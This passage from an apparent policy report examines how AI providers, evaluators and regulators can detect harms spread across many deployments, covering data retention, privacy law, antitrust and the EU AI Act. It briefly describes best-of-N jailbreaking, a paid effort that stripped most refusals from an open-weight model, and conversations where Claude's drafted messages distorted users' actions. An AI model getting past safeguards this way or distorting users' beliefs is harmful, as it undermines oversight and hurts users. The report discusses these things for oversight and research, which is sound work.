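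The Claude study comes slightly closer to evidence of harm. Sharma and colleagues found clusters in which users had sent messages that Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A provider that relied on ratings to find harmful conversations would tend to miss these. If it trained its models to earn better ratings, it might make them more common.

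Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. The kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed, for instance, so the trend may not hold for all conversations.

For privacy reasons, the study could examine only one conversation at a time, so it would have missed dependence that built up over months of harmless-looking chats. OpenAI describes detecting risks that become clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge. Its work on this so far concerns self-harm and harm to others.

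### Why rare harms are hard to count

Even a good AI classifier can give a badly wrong rate for something rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 90 per cent of harmful conversations but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it flags 900 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones. The provider would see a rate of 1.09 per cent, about eleven times the true one. If the true rate doubled, the observed rate would rise only to 1.18 per cent.

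A provider that knows how often its classifier makes each mistake can correct for them:

True rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of harmful conversations caught − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is correct. But if the provider believed the false-alarm rate was 0.9 per cent, it would get 0.0021, more than twice the true rate. Analysing more conversations would not help, because the error comes from the classifier, not chance.

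To measure a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to check about 38,000 harmless conversations. Tamkin and colleagues used human ratings of 200 conversations to test how well Claude could judge which were worrying. A provider could use conversations that users have given it permission to read, or public ones such as WildChat, but neither set is likely to be typical, and the classifier may make different mistakes on other conversations.

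## What the provider cannot see, and who can

Better classifiers would improve a provider's figures only for the conversations it can analyse. Many conversations with its models take place on other companies' computers or leave no record.

Even so, there is a good case that only the model provider can assess population-level risk. Each of the 5,000 pharmacy apps has two extra late appointments, too few for its deployer to distinguish from chance, while the provider's model writes the answers in all 5,000. The provider knows which version wrote each answer, so it can match a change in tone to an update. It can also give a new version to a random half of its customers, which no single deployer can do across other companies' products. For misuse, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight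 variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. A single refused request is unremarkable, so somebody has to keep many of them to recognise the attack.

All of this assumes that the provider holds the traffic from those products, and often it doesn't.

### Traffic that the provider doesn't hold

Anthropic's first published results from Clio came from a million conversations on the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. Tamkin and colleagues were studying use by individuals, so they left out Team and Enterprise accounts and all businesses that connect their own software to Claude. The pharmacy apps would all fall in that last group, so the results would have included none of their conversations.

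Anthropic could reverse that choice, and has since added some business data to its Economic Index. It has less control over gaps caused by contracts and by how customers access the model. The table gives the terms for Claude in early December 2026, according to Anthropic.

| How the customer uses Claude | Who keeps the prompts and answers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's consumer apps | Anthropic |
| Direct connection, most models | Nobody at Anthropic's end, by default |
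| Direct connection, most capable models | Anthropic, for 30 days |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic, on the same terms as a direct connection |
| Amazon Bedrock, or the Google-managed service on Google's cloud | The cloud company, which must keep them for 30 days for the most capable models |
| Older zero data retention contracts | Nobody at Anthropic's end, except for flagged conversations and legal duties |
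| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a newer arrangement | The customer, if it chooses to use its own cloud storage |

Two companies can therefore run the same Claude model on Amazon's cloud, and Anthropic may hold one company's conversations but not the other's. Anthropic's records of business use are also most complete for its most capable models. A pharmacy app that answers routine questions might well use a cheaper model, in which case Anthropic would keep none of the app's conversations by default.

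Clio needs stored conversations, so even safety investigations that use it cannot cover accounts with zero data retention. But a provider can still count some things without storing text. For example, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these accounts. A classifier could similarly check whether each reply about a symptom told the user to see a doctor, update a tally and discard the reply. If the law and the contracts allowed it, the tally would be enough to detect a more reassuring tone.

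With only a tally, the provider could not detect a campaign divided among 20 accounts or dependence that builds up over months, because finding either requires comparing conversations. It also could not examine last year's conversations to answer a new question.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both designed systems that compare conversations without giving the provider's staff the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring of a rolling window of traffic, which the customer can store in its own cloud account. OpenAI offers approved businesses zero data retention even on its most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing a system in August that would send the company a narrow safety signal but not the prompts or answers.

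Anthropic's system can send flags straight to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that in that case nobody at Anthropic reads them, and the customer has to find staff who will. If one group misused stolen accounts at 20 companies, each company's staff would see only their own flag. The monitoring looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons, so it would be unlikely to flag a slight slant in medical advice.

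The missing conversations probably differ from the rest. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and consulted every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Many of these customers, especially in regulated industries, had struggled to use models that required data retention. The customers include companies where a shared fault could do a lot of harm.

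Suppose a provider can analyse a share v of all conversations with its model, and finds signs of some harm in a share r of those. If it knows nothing about the rest, the rate across all conversations could be anywhere in this range:

v · r ≤ overall rate ≤ v · r + (1 − v)

If v is 70 per cent and r is 0.1 per cent, the overall rate is between 0.07 and 30.07 per cent. The upper limit assumes that every hidden conversation is harmful, which is absurd, so the provider would look for a reason to set a lower one. If the hidden rate were at most three times the visible rate, the overall rate would be at most 0.16 per cent. But the provider cannot tell from the visible conversations alone whether "three times" is a safe assumption, so it needs evidence from somebody who knows about the hidden ones.

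### Open-weight models

If a company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, v is zero for that company's use. The developer receives no prompts and may not know that the company uses its model.

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that both start-ups and very large companies are adopting the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading website for open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, however, because a copy that serves millions of people counts the same as one on a student's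 laptop.

The investigation found that Airbnb uses one customised version of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending is a poor measure of how widely companies use the models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

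Even a product's users may not know which model it contains. Anysphere built the main model in Cursor, its programming tool, on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer discovered it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that companies can adapt and rename a model, then use it in other products without disclosing its origin. If the original model had a blind spot, nobody would have a full list of the products that inherited it.

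The chairs established facts about several companies' use of the models without relying on the developers' logs, by requesting documents, holding briefings and obtaining written answers from the companies that deployed the models. This took seven months for three companies, and an investigator without Congress's authority might get fewer answers. The chairs are also campaigning for American alternatives, and they chose the three companies as illustrations, so their findings don't show how common such use is.

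The chairs also recommend an "AI bill of materials", which lists the AI components in a product. Such lists would help people find products with the same fault, but would not show how often the fault harmed anyone.

Researchers can download an open-weight model and test it as thoroughly as its developer can, but the version in use may behave differently. Bot Mutiny reports that it cost an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. Testing the original model would mislead researchers about how the modified copy behaves.

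### Deployers, cloud companies and victims

The provider is hardest to replace as an assessor when thousands of small products share a slight fault that nobody suspects. A large deployer can find some slight faults itself. A trial that can detect a shift from 50.0 to 50.1 per cent needs about 7.8 million people in total. At 80,000 exchanges a day, Airbnb's assistant would reach that many people in 98 days if each exchange involved a different person. Airbnb could also check later outcomes, such as whether a guest contacted it again about the same problem. But the result would apply to Airbnb's customised model and its own customers, and might not hold for medical advice.

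Cloud companies such as AWS come closest to the provider's view across many customers, and they also handle traffic for other developers' models. If AWS stored and compared this traffic, it could notice a customer dividing a forbidden task between two companies' models. Services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests on to many different models, could do the same for the traffic they handle. But cloud companies and routing services don't handle requests that customers send directly to a provider, and they rarely learn what users did with an answer. Customers may also forbid them to store or study conversations.

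Victims can report harm whichever model was involved. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source tool powered by a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If the attacker ran the model privately, DeepSeek had no record of the attack. The banks could still detect the breaches, and a regulator could notice that several had happened in the same few days.

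### Surveys and donated conversations

People who become lonelier or see a doctor too late may not know that a chatbot contributed, so they are unlikely to report it. Researchers can survey people about these outcomes whether or not they use AI. For example, they could ask 16,000 young people whether they feel lonely, have a close friend and have used AI as a companion.

No provider's logs contain a measure comparable to a survey's. A user may mention a friend or complain of loneliness, but the provider doesn't ask all its users the same questions, and it has no conversations with people who don't use its products. A survey can also include users of every company's models, including open-weight ones.

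If the companion users turned out to be lonelier, that wouldn't show that AI was the cause, because lonely people may be more likely to seek company from a chatbot. The survey also couldn't detect very small differences. If a third of a simple random sample of 16,000 had used AI as a companion, comparing them with everyone else could reliably detect a difference in a yes/no answer only if it were at least about 2.4 percentage points, which is much larger than the 0.1-point increase in late appointments.

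When nearly everyone in a country uses the same models, repeated surveys in many countries could help researchers compare places with different levels of exposure, as in Rose's example of soft and hard water. If young people took up AI companions much faster in some countries than in others, researchers could check whether loneliness also rose faster there. But with only a few dozen countries to compare, it would be difficult to separate the effect of AI from other changes.

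People can also donate their chat histories to researchers. With their permission, a researcher could read what the chatbot told them about a symptom, then ask whether and when they saw a doctor. One person's history might include conversations with several companies' models, which no single provider could combine. If 1,000 people donated 200 conversations each, a problem that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 would appear about 200 times, although a few heavy users might account for most of the cases.

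Volunteers may not be typical, and they can leave out conversations that embarrass them. The way researchers collect conversations also affects which uses they find. Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude conversations with two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-1M-Chat. Programming accounted for 15 to 25 per cent of conversations in each of the three sets, but the other common uses differed markedly. WildChat had many requests to write prompts for image generators. LMSYS-1M-Chat had more conversations in which people tested what a model could or would do. Either collection would be a poor basis for estimating how often people ask chatbots about their health.

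### Evaluators inside AI companies

A provider could also let outsiders examine the data it holds. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR, the non-profit evaluator, had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

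Anthropic gave six people from METR, a third-party evaluator, internal access similar to an employee's. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), this access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, details of the models' architecture. The evaluators can observe how Anthropic trains its models and whether its safeguards work, but they cannot search customers' conversations for a slant in medical advice.

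METR has received some usage data by another route, the Anthropic Insights pilot. But the terms of the October arrangement separate the six evaluators from METR's other staff, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. The people who studied the usage data may therefore be unable to discuss it with those who know how Anthropic's safeguards work.

Evaluators can correct a provider's account without access to customer data. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report and, after reading passages that Anthropic had left out of the public version, concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the public information suggested. The terms at the time gave Anthropic a veto, but 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic removed nothing from the review and that METR recommended publishing four of the withheld pieces of information. Although the review concerned the risk that AI models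 might act against their developer's intentions, outsiders could check a provider's claims about its usage analysis in the same way.

Readers may still have to take much of an evaluator's judgement on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

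Such assessments also take a lot of work. This one required about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) notes that there are still no standards for what information embedded evaluators should see. A standard could start with the share of each model's use that the provider can analyse, which reveals nothing about any conversation. Evaluators could check this share against total usage in billing records, which a provider needs even for customers whose conversations it doesn't store. A breakdown by industry would make the figure more useful, because 70 per cent coverage overall could conceal almost none in banking or healthcare. When companies run open-weight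 models themselves, the developer has no billing records from which to calculate total usage.

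## Legal and contractual limits on pooling usage data

Each organisation in the chain sees only part of how people use a model. Several organisations could address this by pooling their data and analysing it together. Whether this is lawful depends on what the records contain and who receives them. Suppose a model provider holds a million conversations in which people in the EU describe symptoms, some from its own chatbot and some from the pharmacy apps. The provider wants to check the conversations for signs of harm, compare them with another provider's, and show the results to a regulator.

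### Checking the records for harm

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Most duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The provider is the controller for its own chatbot, but when a pharmacy offers an app built on the provider's model, the controller is normally the pharmacy. The provider is then a "processor" and may use the conversations only as the pharmacy instructs. To study them for its own purposes, the provider needs the pharmacy's agreement and becomes a controller with its own duties.

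Under the GDPR's rule of purpose limitation, an organisation that collected data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. The provider collected these conversations to answer people's questions. To decide whether safety analysis is compatible with that purpose, the provider must consider how closely the two purposes are related, what users would expect, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect people, and what safeguards it has. Statistical work, however, counts as compatible if there are proper safeguards, the results are aggregate figures, and nobody uses them to make decisions about particular people.

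Research runs of Anthropic's Clio produce only broad patterns, which fits a statistical purpose, but staff can trace the results of its safety runs to accounts. Those results can lead to bans, which are decisions about particular people, so a provider could not justify safety runs as statistics. It would do better to tell users about the safety purpose when it collects their data.

The provider also needs a legal basis, most likely "legitimate interests". This requires a genuine and lawful interest, an analysis that is necessary to pursue it, and a judgement that users' interests don't outweigh it. Preventing harm is easy to defend as an interest, but necessity is harder to show. If 250,000 conversations are enough to detect a change in the model's tone, the provider would struggle to justify analysing all one million.

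Usage data that includes symptoms falls under a stricter rule. The GDPR prohibits the use of health data and other "special categories", such as data about religion or political opinions, unless one of ten exceptions applies, and legitimate interests is not among them. The Court of Justice of the EU reads the prohibition broadly. It ruled in 2024 that a customer who orders medicine from an online pharmacy discloses health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription. In 2023 it ruled that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive.

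The provider could ask users for explicit consent, but the users who agree may not be typical. Other exceptions cover public health, research and statistics, but they generally depend on an EU or national law that authorises the work. The late appointments are therefore harder to investigate lawfully than bad advice about tax forms would be.

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, from which nobody could identify a person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. A total is anonymous if it says only that 31,000 of 250,000 replies failed to suggest seeing a doctor. Removing the account name from a conversation often doesn't make it anonymous, because people describe themselves. At the rate Anthropic found when it tested Clio, about 100,000 of the million conversations would contain private details. The provider also needs a legal basis for analysing the conversations, even if it does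 so only to produce an anonymous total.

### Sending the records to another provider

The provider might pseudonymise its conversations before sending them to a competitor, by replacing account names with random codes and keeping the key. The Court of Justice ruled on a similar transfer in September 2025, in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It sent pseudonymised versions of some comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that the SRB had not told them about the transfer.

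The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) explains that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient that cannot identify the people. But the SRB's duty to inform people applied whether or not Deloitte could identify them, because it depended on whether the SRB itself could do so when it collected the comments. The court sent the case back to a lower court. The ruling interprets a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the law firm A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* describes that regulation as very closely modelled on the GDPR.

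A provider that sends pseudonymised conversations must therefore still tell users who will receive them, and needs a legal basis for sending them. The GDPR might not apply to the recipient, but only if the text identifies nobody. To discover that one group has accounts with both providers, the two would need a shared identifier, such as a scrambled email address, and the recipient would learn from each match whose conversations it had received. The ruling makes it somewhat easier to pool records for counting harms, but does little to help trace a campaign split between providers.

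In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the proposal has not become law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected this change in the position they agreed in October 2026, and added standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament still had to agree its own position before negotiations could begin. The member states would also let companies use sensitive data to train AI models, with safeguards, but this would not obviously help a provider that wants to count harms.

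### Customers' secrets and customer lists

Usage data can be confidential even when it is not personal. A pharmacy chain's prompts may contain its prices, its plans or the instructions that make its app better than a rival's. EU law protects such information as a trade secret if it is secret, it is valuable because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Business customers' contracts also usually restrict what the provider may do with the information, so a provider that passed it to another customer's supplier could face claims for breach of contract.

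The simplest solution is a contract term that permits a specified analysis and lets only totals leave the provider. *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, recommends a similar approach to the information that companies must give each other under the Act. Information would pass between companies that already have contracts with each other. Some of it would be public, some confidential, and the most sensitive would go only to regulators. The paper also suggests that the EU's AI Office publish voluntary template contract terms. Pooling would require a term permitting the analysis in every contract in the chain, because a provider has no direct contract with a pharmacy that uses the model through a cloud reseller.

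Providers also have confidential information of their own, including who their customers are. If only three pharmacy chains in a country use AI, a competitor's sales staff could use a count of one provider's pharmacy conversations there to work out which of the three to call. Clio's research runs have safeguards for small groups of customers as well as individuals, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*. A provider could hide its customers by combining pharmacies with all other shops, but the total might then hide a fault that affects only pharmacies.

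### Whether competitors may share safety data

US and EU competition law forbid competitors from agreeing to compete less, and exchanging commercially sensitive information can also be illegal. The think tank American Action Forum gives the example of Agri Stats, a data service for meat processors. The US Department of Justice alleged that Agri Stats' reports enabled producers to raise prices and reduce output, and the two sides recently settled.

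US agencies used to describe "safety zones" for information exchanges between competitors but have withdrawn them. For surveys of prices and costs, an outside body had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five companies had to contribute to each figure, with none supplying more than 25 per cent of it. AI providers could adopt the same conditions voluntarily, although the last would be hard to meet in a market with a few large companies. If one provider handled 40 per cent of all conversations, no overall total that included it would qualify. The conditions may be stricter than necessary, because counts of bad medical advice are much less useful for fixing prices than price surveys are.

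In September 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. They think a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The suit relies largely on an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the other companies' same-day public responses. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, and Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the work could begin without one.

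The suit is about companies agreeing to offer customers less. Two providers that add up their counts of misleading answers are not agreeing to do that, so the claim would not obviously extend to them. The legal risk would increase if they agreed to withhold a feature until the total fell. Each provider could instead decide separately what to do, which the plaintiffs say they don't object to. Even so, the suit could discourage pooling, because regular meetings about safety data would give future plaintiffs more evidence of contact between competitors.

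In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' answers to a question about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. If existing law can deal with agreements to slow down, as most of the experts believed, it can presumably deal with pooled safety counts, which restrict competition far less. One expert objected to letting safety benefits excuse lost competition, but could still accept pooling if it did not reduce competition.

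As the September lawsuit shows, guidance gives companies limited protection. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that a statement by federal agencies doesn't protect companies from private plaintiffs or state law, and that review letters often take months. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cybersecurity threats, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed a law the next year to protect such sharing.

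The article supports a similar bill for AI, introduced in July 2026, and its authors advised the bill's sponsors. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports an attempt to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill as well. The July bill would protect companies that share information about six kinds of risk, including cyber weapons, biological weapons, loss of control over AI and certain serious risks to critical infrastructure. It might therefore cover a shared fault that could stop many banks or hospitals at once, but it does not appear to cover loneliness, small shifts in opinion or late appointments.

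### The Frontier Model Forum

AI companies already share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that they fund. Its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three categories of information: weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use this information only for specified safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards. Members have shared collections of jailbreaks, among other things, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

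This could help with failures that different companies' models share. If a wording defeats one company's safeguards, the others can test it on their own models before attackers do. But none of the three categories covers ordinary usage totals. The agreement also defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. That definition is a poor fit for an influence campaign that pays for its accounts and asks for help with articles, as the Russian network Politology may have done with both ChatGPT and Claude.

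The Forum kept the agreement narrow, arguing that wider sharing would overwhelm members with information they cannot act on. That makes sense for jailbreaks, where one report is enough to act on. But such a system would leave out a report of two extra late appointments at one pharmacy, which matters only when someone adds it to thousands of others. The Forum also doesn't include SpaceXAI or smaller AI companies, according to Just Security, which notes that members have been cautious even about discussing how to recognise attempts to copy their models.

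### Giving the records to regulators and researchers

If a law requires the provider to hand records to a regulator, that law can serve as the legal basis for sharing them under the GDPR. For health data, the law must also meet the conditions of one of the GDPR's exceptions for such data. A provider that volunteers the records needs another legal basis, and the regulator needs a legal power to use them. If the regulator is outside the EU, the provider must also follow the GDPR's rules on international transfers. None of these requirements apply to anonymous totals, though the totals may still contain business secrets.

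Providers may hesitate to volunteer even totals. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's director told Congress that companies need to know when an agency might have to publish sensitive information they gave it voluntarily. The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to reporting duties. Although the Forum represents the companies that would have to report, the incentive is real, because a provider that looks for a harm and finds it may be worse off than one that never looked.

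Researchers can request data separately under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and need it for their project. If the regulator approves the application, it requires the company to provide the data. The research must concern what the Digital Services Act calls systemic risks. These include harm to elections, public health and mental well-being, and the list differs from the one in the AI Act.

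Those subjects match the harms from small effects well, but the access is too narrow. Article 40 covers a chatbot only if the Commission has designated the chatbot or a search service within it. A model that pharmacies connect to their own software is neither a platform nor a search engine, so Article 40 does not cover the pharmacies' conversations with it. A company that is covered can also ask the regulator to change a request if the company doesn't have the data, or if giving access would seriously endanger trade secrets.

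### Adding up without exchanging records

Providers can calculate a joint total without showing each other even their own counts. Suppose providers A, B and C have found 420, 310 and 150 replies that wrongly reassured someone. Each splits its count into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

| | True count | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C |
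|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 420 | 5,210 | −3,870 | −920 |
| From B | 310 | −1,640 | 2,480 | −530 |
| From C | 150 | 760 | −1,905 | 1,295 |
| Sum | 880 | 4,330 | −3,295 | −155 |

Each provider adds up the pieces it holds and announces the result. The three results add up to 880, the correct total, but no provider has seen another's count. Real systems use a much larger range of numbers and arithmetic that makes every piece look random. The providers can repeat the procedure with their numbers of conversations to get the exposure denominator.

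The method needs at least three participants, because with two, each could subtract its own count from the total to get the other's. If A and B cooperate, they can work out C's count in the same way. The method also cannot detect a provider that enters a false number or defines "wrongly reassured" more narrowly than the others, and each provider still needs permission to analyse its own conversations. But the method gives competitors much less reason to fear the exchange. The Mercatus Center, a US research centre, has asked the antitrust agencies to cover privacy-enhancing technologies, which include this method, in new guidance.

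Daily totals of failed applications would show whether failures cluster on the same days, which a yearly total would hide. Totals could also settle the question of late appointments if the provider gave two versions of its model to random halves of each pharmacy's users. Each pharmacy would then need to contribute only four numbers: the number of users and the number of late appointments in each half.

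A total would miss any harm that can be detected only by connecting records. If a campaign has ten accounts with each of two providers, it adds 20 to a count that already includes thousands of innocent users. Someone who becomes dependent on chatbots by talking to three of them every night would be counted as three moderate users. Totals can also hide harm to one group, as the hiring vendor's overall figures did. Because providers have to agree beforehand on what to count, a joint total won't reveal a harm nobody has thought of.

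A related technique, private set intersection, lets two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. Each provider scrambles its list of email addresses or payment cards with a secret key, the other scrambles it again with its own, and they compare the doubly scrambled lists for matches. This could expose a campaign that used one card for both subscriptions, but careful operators would use different cards. Because matches point to particular people, the GDPR would also apply in full.

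### Surveillance or blindness

Privacy advocates have good reason to worry that pooling usage data for safety would become surveillance. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and legal trouble, and a store of such conversations would attract hackers, police and litigants whatever its original purpose. Litigants are already seeking chat records. In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a US court ordered the company in 2025 to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million de-identified ones. The privacy group noyb's *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* shows that some advocates have little trust in promises about AI data, though its complaint is about the Digital Omnibus, not pooling.

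The EU's highest court has been wary of collecting everyone's data in case some of it proves useful. In 2014 it struck down a law that made telecoms companies keep, for between six months and two years, records of who contacted whom. Chat records also include what people said, which those records did not. Searching pooled data would also flag innocent people. If a search of 100 million accounts wrongly flagged one in 10,000, staff would have to investigate 10,000 innocent users.

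Tallies, victims' reports and surveys can reveal some harms that appear only across many deployments, even if no provider stores conversations. The argument that zero data retention would make all such harms undetectable therefore goes too far. But a provider still needs records to connect accounts or to investigate a harm that nobody anticipated.

How much usage data a provider needs to keep depends on which harm it is looking for. A random sample is enough to measure a rate. If one conversation in 1,000 shows some sign of harm, a 1 per cent sample of 100 million conversations would contain about 1,000 of them, give or take about 32, and the provider could delete the other 99 million conversations. A 1 per cent sample of accounts is nearly useless for detecting a campaign with 20 accounts. The provider would need at least two of those accounts to notice a connection, and the chance that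 the sample includes two or more is under 2 per cent.

Privacy is therefore a much weaker objection to counting harms than to searching for campaigns, because searching requires nearly everyone's records for at least a short time. Anthropic's rule of keeping 30 days of traffic to its most capable models limits that intrusion to the models an attacker could do the most damage with. But a campaign like the Iranian one, which used a model to polish articles for seven invented journalists, doesn't need such a capable model. It could switch to a cheaper one and connect to it directly, in which case its conversations wouldn't be stored by default.

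## Systemic risk duties under the EU AI Act

Model providers mostly decide for themselves how closely to watch the use of their models, within the limits of contracts and privacy law. The EU AI Act makes part of that choice a duty. Since August 2025, companies offering the most advanced general-purpose models in the EU have had to assess and reduce "systemic risk". In finance, the term means risk to the whole financial system, but the Act uses it for a defined class of large-scale risk from these models. If that definition covers the late appointments in the pharmacy example, the model provider does have a duty to assess and reduce the risk of them.

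### The definition, clause by clause

According to the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a systemic risk has to meet three conditions.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The risk of a model helping a novice design a weapon would qualify if only the best models could do it. The risk of a model telling someone that a headache is probably nothing would not, on an ordinary reading, because much weaker models can do that too. An ability that only the best models had in 2024 may also be commonplace by 2026, and a risk that depends on that ability could drop out of the definition just as millions of people start using it.

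The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to, for example, public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Ten thousand late appointments a year harm public health, although a provider could dispute whether that harm is significant in a union of about 450 million people.

Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model through the companies that build on it to their customers. A fault that 5,000 pharmacy apps inherit from one model easily meets this condition. It arguably meets the market condition too, but it probably fails the capabilities condition.

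The Act's recitals, introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, describe systemic risk more broadly. Under Recital 110 in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, systemic risk increases with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and also depends on how reliable and fair the model is. The examples include harmful bias, disinformation, and a single event that sets off a chain reaction across a whole city or field of activity. Under Recital 111 in the same copy, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities *or* a significant market impact due to its reach. But the same sentence starts from the premise that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so lawyers could cite it for or against the broader reading.

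### Which models are covered

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, the systemic risk duties cover a model if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact.

When deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, the Commission considers seven criteria in Annex XIII, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. Most concern the model's size, training and abilities, but two concern its users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. It also considers the number of registered end users, but the annex sets no threshold for this. Neither number automatically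 leads to designation.

The pharmacy model has 5,000 business customers, half the number needed for the presumption, even though those customers' apps have 10 million users. The criteria work even less well for open-weight models, because such a model could have millions of users but hardly any registered ones.

### What providers must do

*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives providers of these models four duties. They must test the model, including through adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level"; report serious incidents; and protect the model against cyberattack. The risks to assess include those that come from the use of the model, so the assessment must extend beyond the provider's own products. This scope is far wider than that of the robot maker's draft safety case.

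A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, describes one way to comply. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, and those that don't follow it have to show that they comply by other means. The code's safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to identify systemic risks, estimate their probability and severity, and hold a model back if the risks are unacceptable.

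Every signatory must assess four listed risks: weapons of mass destruction and related accidents, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means enabling someone to strategically distort people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

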